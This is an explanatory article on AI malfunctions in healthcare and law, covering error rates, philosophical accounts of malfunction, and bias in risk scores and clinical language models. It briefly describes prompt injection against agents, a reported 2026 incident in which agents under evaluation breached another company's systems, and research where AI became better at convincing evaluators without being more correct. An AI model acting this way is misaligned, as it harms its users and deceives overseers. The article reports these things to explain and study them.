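# AI malfunctions in healthcare and law: biased decisions, unreliable outputs and their sociotechnical causes

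## What counts as a malfunction in an AI system

A malfunction in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an unintended failure to do what the system is supposed to do, or an unwanted effect it produces while doing it. Both kinds have occurred in medicine and law. In healthcare, researchers found tools that underestimated the needs of patients from marginalised racial and ethnic backgrounds (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). A patient whom such a tool scores too low can lose a place in a care programme to someone no sicker. In law, attorneys who relied on a language model filed briefs citing precedents that did not exist, and some faced professional consequences.

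### Systems that score and systems that write

The healthcare tools were predictive models. A predictive model takes information about a person, such as age, diagnoses or past arrests, and returns a number or a category, such as a 12% chance of readmission or a "high risk" of reoffending. Its developers fit it to past cases whose outcomes they already know. The deployer, which is the hospital, court, firm or agency that uses the system, then usually sets a threshold, and scores above it trigger an action such as a call from a nurse or a flag in a file. The output is short, and people can often check it later against what happened.

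The attorneys used a generative language model, which produces text one fragment at a time by computing which fragments are likely to come next and picking one. Nobody can list the right outputs in advance. A generated discharge letter may contain thirty-nine correct statements and one wrong one, which may be a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported content presented as fact.

Predictive and generative systems both get their behaviour from data. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, as learning tasks from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. When the model makes an error in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called "weights", to reduce future errors. Many risk scores are far simpler, but their coefficients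 also come from past cases. Some systems fit both categories. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank CVs is using a generative model for prediction, and can measure its errors in the same way as a predictive model's.

### Counting the errors of a score

Suppose a hospital runs a model over 1,000 patients to find the 100 who have some condition. The figures are hypothetical.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
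|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the condition, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or about 47%.

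This model catches four-fifths of the sick patients and wrongly flags only a tenth of the healthy ones, but slightly more than half of its flags are wrong because there are nine healthy patients for every sick one. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the positive predictive value is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If the same model, with the same *s* and *f*, runs in a population where only 2% have the condition, the value drops to 14%, or 16 true flags among 114. Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The model classifies 890 of the original 1,000 patients correctly, while a rule that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly.

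Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and usually the false positive rate too. Choosing a threshold therefore requires judging whether false positives or missed cases do more harm, and the person who makes that judgement may not be the one harmed.

Many models also output a probability, and calibration is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to 50 patients, about 10 of them should have the condition. A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. One that assigned every patient in the table a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated across the group but would not separate the sick from the well.

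No such table exists for generated text until someone decides what to count. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. That figure depends on which questions the researchers asked and what they considered harmful, so it carries over to another clinic even less well than a sensitivity, which itself transfers poorly.

### Misuse, attack, loss of control and systemic risk

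Bengio sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions differ from malicious use in that they can hurt people even when every user means well. When a fraudster uses AI to imitate a relative's voice and obtain a bank transfer, the system does what its user wants, so this is malicious use rather than a malfunction.

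Deliberate attacks are harder to classify. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) will read. The agent then acts against its own user. Bengio and colleagues distinguish such attacks from unintended failures, which is reasonable because somebody intended the result. But the weakness that let the attacker in was already there and was unintended, so it is a defect even if only attackers exploit it.

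The Safety Reports classify loss of control as a malfunction, though an unusual one. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. An incident that summer cast doubt on this judgement, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel defines loss of control more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the agents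 in this incident, and the panel does not predict severe loss of control. An invented citation involves no loss of control, because the lawyer could have stopped using the system or looked up the case at any time.

Systemic risks, as the Safety Reports use the term, come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI.) A malfunction can contribute to a systemic risk. If hospitals everywhere depend on a few models, that dependence is a systemic risk because a malfunction such as a single bug can disrupt them all at once. The 2026 edition also classifies automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, as a systemic risk, under risks to human autonomy. But automation bias may also turn a wrong output into a harm in a particular ward or courtroom,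 so any study of malfunctions in healthcare and law has to cover it too.

### How the Safety Reports drew the category

The reports grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series. The range of problems that "malfunction" covers has changed from one edition to the next.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), in its interim edition of May 2024, lists "product functionality issues" under risks from malfunctions, alongside bias and underrepresentation, and loss of control. The phrase comes from consumer products, and the interim edition suggests that AI products may be like others in that people get hurt because they misunderstand what a product can do or because the guidance for using it is poor. It reproduces a taxonomy from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*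 (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which argues that scholars and policymakers debate whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it works. The taxonomy has four branches. The first covers tasks that are impossible, in concept or in practice. The second covers engineering failures, including bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features. The third covers failures that appear only after deployment, including failure under attack, so it draws that line in a different place from the 2026 edition. The fourth covers communication failures, in which someone falsifies, overstates or misrepresents what the system can do, so even a vendor's brochure can be part of a malfunction.

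The January 2025 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) replaced the term "product functionality issues" with "reliability issues", and defines reliability as the ability to perform an intended function consistently. Reliability is narrower than safety, since a dependable component can still be part of a harmful deployment. The report still traces reliability failures to misconceptions about what models can do, as well as to technical limits. Bias still has its own section under malfunctions, where it is defined as systematic error that favours certain groups or worldviews. That section also covers discrimination, the unfair treatment of people because of attributes such as race, gender or age.

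The February 2026 edition dropped the section on bias, leaving only reliability and loss of control under the heading of malfunctions. In a note on scope, Bengio and colleagues explain that they had narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and that the 2025 edition had also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bias still appears in their table of reliability problems, which lists "inaccurate and biased medical information" as an example of hallucination. Two earlier editions had treated a skewed risk score as a malfunction, and the change in scope gives no reason to think it has stopped being one.

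### Dysfunction, misfunction and the trouble with software

The reports use "intended function" with little attention to what determines a function or whether software can fail to perform one. Philosophers of technology have examined both questions. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) begins by distinguishing dysfunction from misfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when it does not, or cannot, do what it should, like an old windscreen wiper that leaves the glass streaked. It misfunctions when it can do its job but also has unintended and undesirable effects, like a film camera that takes good pictures but burns the photographer's hand.

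A token is one particular item, such as the wiper on a particular car, and a type is the design it shares with other items. A token dysfunctions if it is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if other cheap dart guns miss as often. Dysfunction also depends on the token's capacity rather than on a single result, so an anti-aircraft missile in working order may still miss its target.

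Floridi and colleagues say an artefact misfunctions when using it produces some side effect, the effect gives people a reason not to use it, and comparable artefacts do the same job without it. Under the last condition, an oven that scorches the kitchen floor because it lacks a heat shield misfunctions, since other ovens can cook without doing so. A petrol car that pollutes does not misfunction, because all petrol engines produce exhaust. These judgements can change as technology does. Once clean vehicles are widely available at comparable cost, exhaust starts to look like an avoidable defect.

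One might object that misfunction is a superfluous category, because a camera's function is to take pictures without burning anyone, and a camera that burns its user fails at that function. Floridi and colleagues reply that the list of harms a thing should avoid is endless, so a function that included them all would be unusable. Not burning the user is instead a constraint on how the camera does its job. The objection is stronger for biased models. A health score that ranks most patients well but underrates one group is ineffective for that group, which sounds like dysfunction. It also has an unwanted effect while doing its job tolerably overall, which sounds like misfunction. The label depends on whether working for every group is part of the score's function or a constraint on it, and people who agree on all the facts about the score may well disagree about that.

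According to the paper, a software token cannot dysfunction, because every copy of a program contains the same instructions and none can do its job worse than the others unless the hardware fails. Token misfunction is impossible for a similar reason. In 2008, for example, a patch for the online game EVE Online used a file name that the operating system needed for starting up, and several thousand computers would not start. The mistake was in the design, so every copy of the patch had it and there was no correct copy to compare them with.

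Floridi and colleagues argue that a software type cannot dysfunction either. Suppose a programmer means to multiply *x* by *y* but mistakenly writes code that adds them. The program adds correctly, so the fault is in the design, and the designer is responsible for it. On their account, software can malfunction only in the loose sense that a type can misfunction compared with similar software. For example, one word processor might restart whenever the user performs some unusual sequence of steps, while a comparable one does not.

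Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, similarly concludes that there are hardware problems and programming errors but no separate category of computational malfunction. *How to Explain Miscomputation*, by contrast, treats miscomputation as a special kind of malfunction and argues that a theory of computation is deficient if it cannot explain it.

In the most direct reply, *Can't Software Malfunction?*, the philosophers de Haas and Houkes (2025) argue that the case against software malfunction rests on two presuppositions: that the engineer determines everything the machine does through the software ("complete control"), and that the software is a closed unit ("self-containedness"). Neither fits current practice. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it reliably, and many other people and activities now come between the person who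 writes a program and the machine that runs it. Performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. In a short note on the paper, also titled *Can't software malfunction?*, de Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed, or who, if anyone, could have anticipated it.

They reply that people who complain that software let them down are not thinking of bit-for-bit copies on sound hardware. That seems right, but it does not show that two such copies would behave differently.

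### When nobody wrote the function down

All of these philosophers write about software in general, and the argument is harder to apply to learned models. Floridi and colleagues describe programming as a chain from a specification to a function that satisfies it, then to an algorithm, code and a physical machine. Someone can check each link against the one before. Training removes the middle links. The developer supplies examples, something to predict or maximise, and a procedure for adjusting the weights. Training then produces the function, so there is no line of code that contains an error like the mistaken plus sign.

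Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent may have learned to fetch coins badly or to travel to a location well. Both would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the researchers could not have used training scores to tell which it had learned. A programmer can reread code to look for a mistyped operator, but Bengio and colleagues say that developers of general-purpose models often cannot meaningfully explain a model's behaviour, foresee particular failures or demonstrate that they will not happen.

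Calling every such case a design error makes the term cover the choice of training cases, the accuracy of their labels, the choice of what to predict, and coincidences in the data that nobody noticed. A design error then need not be a mistake that a competent designer would have avoided, yet that assumption made it plausible to say that the designer, rather than the software, had failed.

Identical copies of an AI system can also differ in how reliably they perform. Bengio gives the example of a model meant to support expecting mothers in rural Malawi, which will not work as expected if its training data came from mothers in urban Canada. Copies used in the two places would run the same instructions but differ in reliability. Even a single copy of a language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, because language models commonly choose among likely continuations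 partly at random.

Floridi and colleagues' insistence on justified expectation does carry over to AI systems. A model with a sensitivity of 80% misses 20 of the 100 sick patients in the table. No single miss shows that the model has malfunctioned, just as one stray missile doesn't show a malfunction, because a model of that type normally misses that many. A miss rate higher than people had good reason to expect, or errors concentrated in one kind of patient, would be evidence of malfunction.

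Engineers distinguish failures from faults. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) defines a failure as a departure from the desired or expected behaviour, such as semantically incorrect text, and a fault as its cause, which may lie in the algorithm, the model's design or the quality of the data. A fault can stay hidden for a long time. This distinction avoids metaphysical questions and lets engineers say that a system has failed before they know where the fault is, which is the usual order with learned systems.

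### Three awkward cases

Suppose a hospital network wants to find the patients who most need extra care, and commissions a model that predicts next year's spending on each patient. Spending is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for need. The model predicts spending accurately, so it meets its specification. But it gives a low rank to people who need care and do not get it, because little is spent on them. Floridi and colleagues would find the error in the specification, which one can judge only by asking whether it serves the intention behind it. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem goal misspecification, and cite an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct. The hospital network's system malfunctions in use because it does not find the people in need it was deployed to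 find. The fault lies in the choice of target, so testing the model against that target would never reveal it.

A doctor can also misread the output of a model that works as expected. For example, a doctor who learns that the model in the table has a sensitivity of 80% might see a flag and conclude that the patient has an 80% chance of being ill, when the true figure is 47%. It would be odd to say that the model malfunctioned. But if the screen shows only the words "high risk", and most doctors take them to mean "probably ill", the mistake begins to look like a flaw in the product. Raji and colleagues include this kind of problem among their communication failures. Whether it counts as a malfunction therefore depends on what the system includes. The model alone did not malfunction, but a system made up of the model, the screen and the doctor may well have, because its purpose is to give patients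 the right treatment.

The last case is a tool used for a job it was never meant to do. Floridi and colleagues do not count poor performance as dysfunction when the designer did not intend the use and common usage does not sanction it. In their example, a telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not a dysfunctional doorstop, because it is not a doorstop at all. The same defence is weaker for a chatbot that invents case law, because common usage can turn many tasks into proper functions, especially for a product sold as able to do nearly everything. OpenAI also publicised the performance of GPT-4, released in 2023, on a legal test. As Bengio relates in the interim edition, OpenAI reported that the model had passed a mock bar exam and done better than roughly nine in ten candidates, and some lawyers started using it because they trusted that result. Its percentile was substantially lower when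 compared with first-time candidates who had passed the exam. The 2025 edition lists users applying systems to unsuitable tasks as one source of reliability issues, which includes cases that a strict reading of the doorstop rule would exclude. The stricter reading suits a narrow tool with a clear label. If an insurer borrows a sepsis score to decide claims and the decisions are bad, the insurer has chosen the wrong tool and the score has not malfunctioned.

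### Whose intention fixes the function

Each of these verdicts depended on somebody's purpose. Floridi and colleagues trace the whole issue of malfunction to gaps between the function a designer intends and the purpose a user has in mind. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as intended by "the developer or user", which doesn't address cases where the two want different things. The definition also leaves out the deployer, who in a hospital or court is often neither. The developer of a score that predicts rearrest may intend only an accurate forecast. The court that buys it may want fewer people in jail before trial, and the judge who reads it may want a reason to give for a decision. The defendant wants to avoid being one of the 90 people in the table who were wrongly flagged. The score could do everything its developer intended and still not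 give the court, the judge or the defendant what they want.

Most definitions give the least weight to the people a system is used on. Bengio and colleagues count "specific communities" and society as a whole among the relevant parties when they discuss misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with human intentions, but not when they discuss ordinary unreliability. The conditions for misfunction have a similar gap. They require that a side effect give one a reason not to use the artefact, and the photographer with the burnt hand has such a reason. A hospital whose score underrates some of its patients may have none if the score saves money and nobody complains, although the patients, who don't use the score themselves, do have one.

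A definition of malfunction can take account of the people an AI system affects, even though they did not write its specification. The developer's public claims and the deployer's chosen use can determine the system's purpose, and the interests of the people affected can limit how it pursues that purpose. These limits apply even if nobody thought of them beforehand. Floridi and colleagues, for example, count an oven that scorches the kitchen floor as misfunctioning, although its buyers never stipulated that it should not. Whether the system malfunctioned is a separate question from who is responsible for the harm, which depends partly on whether somebody should have foreseen it.

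## How automated decisions come to disadvantage a group

People who call an automated decision biased may mean that it is systematically wrong, that it leaves one group worse off than another, or that it breaks discrimination law. A decision can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

Statistical bias is an error that does not average out. A thermometer that always reads one degree high is biased in this sense, but it disadvantages a group only if the error is larger for some people than for others. Outcomes can be unequal without any error. Counting who received what reveals the inequality, which may have an innocent explanation, as when a maternity ward admits no men. For hiring, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has a rule of thumb, described in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020), that every group's acceptance rate should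 be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If 25% of women receive job offers and no group does better, at least 20% of men should receive them.

The law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and whoever applies the rule cannot justify it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an electricity company that required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs. The requirements shut out far more Black workers than White ones, and the company could not show that they were related to performing the jobs. Plaintiffs in disparate impact cases do not have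 to prove intent, which is partly why job applicants suing the software company Workday over its hiring tools rely on this kind of claim.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The hypothetical hospital network that predicted spending to find patients in need has a real counterpart. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems use to pick patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointment slots. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such scores to roughly 200 million people a year.

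Outsiders can usually study such products only through their outputs, but Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the score's inputs, its objective, and the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th.

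If the score had measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score. The gap is therefore unlikely to have come from how doctors record diagnoses.

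Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without the health gap. Starting at the 97th-percentile cut-off, they repeatedly swapped a healthier White patient just above the line for a sicker Black patient just below it, and stopped when the two were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up only about 12% of the whole sample, so a simple count of selected patients, which ignores how much sicker the Black patients were, would have made the original score appear to favour them.

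This happened because the developer had trained the score to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year, and it predicted them about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower on average.

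Using predicted cost to decide who gets extra care can disadvantage a group even when the predictions are perfect. As a simplified example, suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A perfect forecast would be $8,000 for both a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. They would get the same score and the same chance of extra care, although the Black patient is sicker.

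All the patients in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust and doctors' biases. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which looks more like delayed care than better health.

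To measure how much the prediction target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in what they predicted, and none used race as an input. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs these patients accounted for | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
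|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group, and the model still identified many high-cost patients. That share was well below the simulated 46.5%, partly because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no one can know in advance.

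Even a hospital that runs the programme only to save money has reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. The programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost is a reasonable target for such a hospital, but predicting avoidable costs instead was enough to raise the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%.

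The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use the case as an example of poor risk perception. By their account, the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy hid it. The problem would have been easy to miss because the industry judged such scores by how well they predicted cost, and a developer who checked the cost forecasts separately for Black and White patients would have found almost nothing wrong.

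### Labels, samples and instruments

A model learns to reproduce recorded answers, called labels. Even when it has a sensible target, it can fail if the people who recorded the labels made skewed judgements. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency triage, contrasts a set of hospital records in which the urgency labels are nurses' first assessments, which can be mistaken, with a set in which experts agreed on the labels afterwards.

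Random errors in labels mostly make a model less precise, but errors that consistently disadvantage one group train the model to do the same. This can easily happen with pain, because no laboratory test measures it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which half of the White medical trainees accepted false claims about how Black and White bodies differ, and those trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model trained on ratings like theirs would still look accurate when tested against similar ratings. Arrest records raise a similar worry, because criminal risk scores such as COMPAS use them as evidence of offending even though they partly reflect where police look.

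A model can also disadvantage a group that is underrepresented in its training data. Suppose a disease produces one set of symptoms in group A and sometimes a different set in group B, and a developer has 950 cases from A and 50 from B. A model that gets every case in A right and half of those in B would be 97.5% accurate overall. The developer could easily miss the problem, and fixing it would only slightly improve the model's overall performance in training. Kusner and Loftus suspect that this is why face detection software struggles with Black faces. People can also be missing from the data entirely. A hospital's records leave out people who never came to the hospital, and they may have the greatest unmet need.

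Inputs can also be wrong. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from the red and infrared light that passes through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices more often read too high on darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared the readings with arterial blood samples from hospital patients and found that the oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A warning score that uses the reading will include the same error. Changing the target, which worked for the care management score, would do little here, because a model cannot distinguish a patient who is short of oxygen from one who has the same reading but is not, unless some other input differs between them.

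Kidney-function equations included race deliberately. Measuring kidney function directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In the studies behind the CKD-EPI equation of 2009, Black participants had better measured kidney function than others with the same creatinine level. The equation therefore multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 for Black patients. A blood test that gave an estimate of 18 for a White patient gave about 21 for a Black patient of the same age and sex. US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so the multiplier could make a sick Black patient start later.

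In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended estimating kidney function with an equation that does not include race. The old equation applied an average from particular study populations to anyone recorded as Black, whatever that person's ancestry or build. Including race did reduce the average error among study participants, and the new equation tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black patients and overestimate it slightly in others.

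The oximeter resembles indirect discrimination, since everyone gets the same device but its errors differ between groups. The kidney equation looks more like direct discrimination, because two people with identical blood tests received different results because of race. Removing race from the equation ended that difference in treatment. That remedy was unavailable for the care management score because its developer had already excluded race from the inputs.

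### Why deleting race does not remove the disparity

Suppose 50 sick patients in group A and 50 in group B all need a specialist equally. In the past, doctors referred 80% of the sick patients in A and 40% of those in B, wherever they lived. A hospital trains a model to predict referrals, deleting each patient's group from the data but keeping their home district.

| District | Sick patients in A | Sick patients in B | Past referrals | Model's score |
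|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 10 | 36 of 50 | 72% |
| South | 10 | 40 | 24 of 50 | 48% |

The doctors referred 32 patients from A and 4 from B in the north, and 8 from A and 16 from B in the south. If the hospital now refers every patient with a score above 60%, it refers everyone in the north and nobody in the south. Those referrals include 40 of the 50 sick patients in A (80%) and 10 of the 50 in B (20%). The doctors had referred 80% of the sick patients in A and 40% of those in B, so the gap has widened, although the model has no record of anyone's group.

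Deleting the district as well would solve the problem in this example, because all the sick patients would then get the same score. Real records are harder to clean. The care management score, for example, used diagnoses, procedures, medications, insurance type and detailed past costs, and past costs directly reflect the lower spending on Black patients. Kusner and Loftus write that researchers can face a choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data. Their example is a parole algorithm that ignores ethnic origin but counts previous offences, a number that can itself reflect biased policing.

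Deleting race from the hospital's records would also make the disparity harder to find. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients with the same score only because the hospital had recorded race, even though the score did not use it.

### Decisions that become data

Past decisions shape the data used to train the next model. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the police have long sent 60% of their patrols to one of them. If arrests are proportional to patrols, 60% of arrests happen there. A model trained on those arrests then recommends sending 60% of patrols there again, and the data never show that the crime rates are equal. If the police instead send every patrol to the neighbourhood with the higher forecast, arrests in the other one stop and it appears to have no crime.

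A similar loop could form in healthcare. A patient who misses out on a care programme may see fewer doctors, receive fewer diagnoses and cost less, and so get a low score again the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues did not demonstrate such a loop, but it is plausible for a cost-based score because the programmes raise some kinds of spending among the people who join them.

### Language models and the patient's label

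Language models complicate this picture because they learn from enormous amounts of text rather than being trained on a single medical target. A doctor may also mention a patient's race, income or housing in the prompt. Researchers usually test the models by giving them the same case many times and changing only the description of the patient.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models sometimes changed their advice on triage, tests, treatment and mental health assessment even though the clinical details were identical. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised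 no further testing for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for cases labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. It adds that they recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups.

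Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) applied the same benchmark to OpenEvidence, a model that draws its answers from medical literature and that tens of thousands of US physicians use daily. It reports that the model's advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across 100 cases and 20 labels, but its advice on mental health screening was not. The model recommended screening in 9% of responses when the case had no label, in 22% to 24% when the label was transgender, and in 78% to 87% when the patient was unhoused. Access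 to the literature may have reduced the labels' influence on decisions that guidelines spell out, but not on mental health screening, which is more discretionary.

Tests that focus on race and sex have found much smaller effects in recent models. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) submitted 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under ten combinations of race and sex, plus two controls. All three models' answers shifted systematically. GPT-5.4, for example, recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients. But every shift on the rating scales was smaller than 6% of one step. The models' diagnoses agreed with one another barely more often than they would by chance, so a patient's treatment would have depended far more on which model the dentist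 used than on the patient's race.

Young and Matthews found no reliable differences by patient race or sex when they tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on pain cases that stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the average differences in pain ratings were too small to matter by their margin of one point on a ten-point scale. Their evidence on opioids is weaker, since the smaller of their two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Small, inexpensive models were also overrepresented in the panel. The choice of model and settings again mattered more than the patient's race or sex, with the White male reference patient receiving the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

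Some of the disagreement between studies may come from their methods, since a language model can change its answer between identical runs. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned caution with controlled substances. They call this rate the noise floor. If changing a patient's race alters 10% of answers and rerunning the same prompt alters 9%, race may explain very little of the change in answers. Few earlier audits reported the noise floor. Prompt wording can also affect results. Saravi and colleagues found that adding fields for race and sex marked "Not stated" changed some models' outputs.

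The way a question is posed may also affect how biased the answer is. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which tested ten models on relative decisions, found that GPT-4o's recommendations also shifted when the researchers changed the demographic labels on real, de-identified cases. An audit that Young and Matthews cite used cases from the same database to ask for pain ratings and opioid recommendations, and found that race and sex made no difference to GPT-4's or Gemini's answers. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* cautions that requiring a single diagnosis may increase the bias, because the model cannot hedge or list alternatives.

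The 2026 results suggest that labels such as homelessness now affect clinical models' outputs more than race alone does, at least in the tasks researchers have tried. A triage audit that Young and Matthews cite fits this pattern, having found harmful changes in priority from psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use, but none from race, language or insurance.

A model that passes these tests could still disadvantage a group. The care management score would have passed because it did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race could not alter it. Changing that record also would not change the missed appointments, late diagnoses and low past spending that may have resulted from being Black. Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of a characteristic are as easy to change as a name.

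### Differences that reflect clinical need

Doctors may sometimes have good reason to treat groups differently. Sickle cell disease is more common in people of African ancestry, and an unhoused patient may be more likely than others to have an untreated psychiatric illness. A label is informative if it changes the probability of illness for a patient whose symptoms are already known. These audits hold the symptoms constant, but that doesn't show that a change in advice is unjustified. Saravi and colleagues call their result "demographic-cue sensitivity" rather than clinical bias because they did not check which recommendations were correct.

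The size of a shift also does not show whether a difference in illness justifies it. Even a jump as large as OpenEvidence's, from 9% to around 80% for unhoused patients, could have come from a modest rise in estimated risk if most of the cases were already just below the model's threshold for recommending screening.

One remedy is to choose cases in which the label should not matter. Young and Matthews included a broken thigh bone, which clinicians can recognise without knowing the patient's income. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, chose complaints such as cough, headache and chest pain because they had little or no link to patients' backgrounds. Chest pain is a doubtful choice, since the risk of heart disease differs between men and women. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*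 (2026) instead told the models to judge only clinical severity and to ignore race, insurance, housing and similar facts. If a model's judgement still changes with these facts, it has failed to follow the instruction, although ignoring them may not be good medicine in every case.

Tracking what happens to patients gives stronger evidence. Suppose a model recommends psychiatric assessment for 80 of 100 unhoused patients and 9 of 100 others, and doctors assess everyone it flags. If they find a treatable illness in 40 of the 80 and in 4 or 5 of the 9, the flags are about equally informative for both groups, and the higher rate reflects need. If they find a treatable illness in only 8 of the 80, the model is sending many unhoused patients to assessments they do not need. The doctors would also have to assess a sample of the patients the model did not flag to find those it had missed.

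A study that tests a score for bias has to use an outcome that the suspected bias has not already distorted. Psychiatric diagnoses may be a poor choice if clinicians diagnose unhoused people more readily. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests and blood pressure alongside recorded diagnoses, and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. When they used cost as the outcome instead, the score looked almost unbiased.

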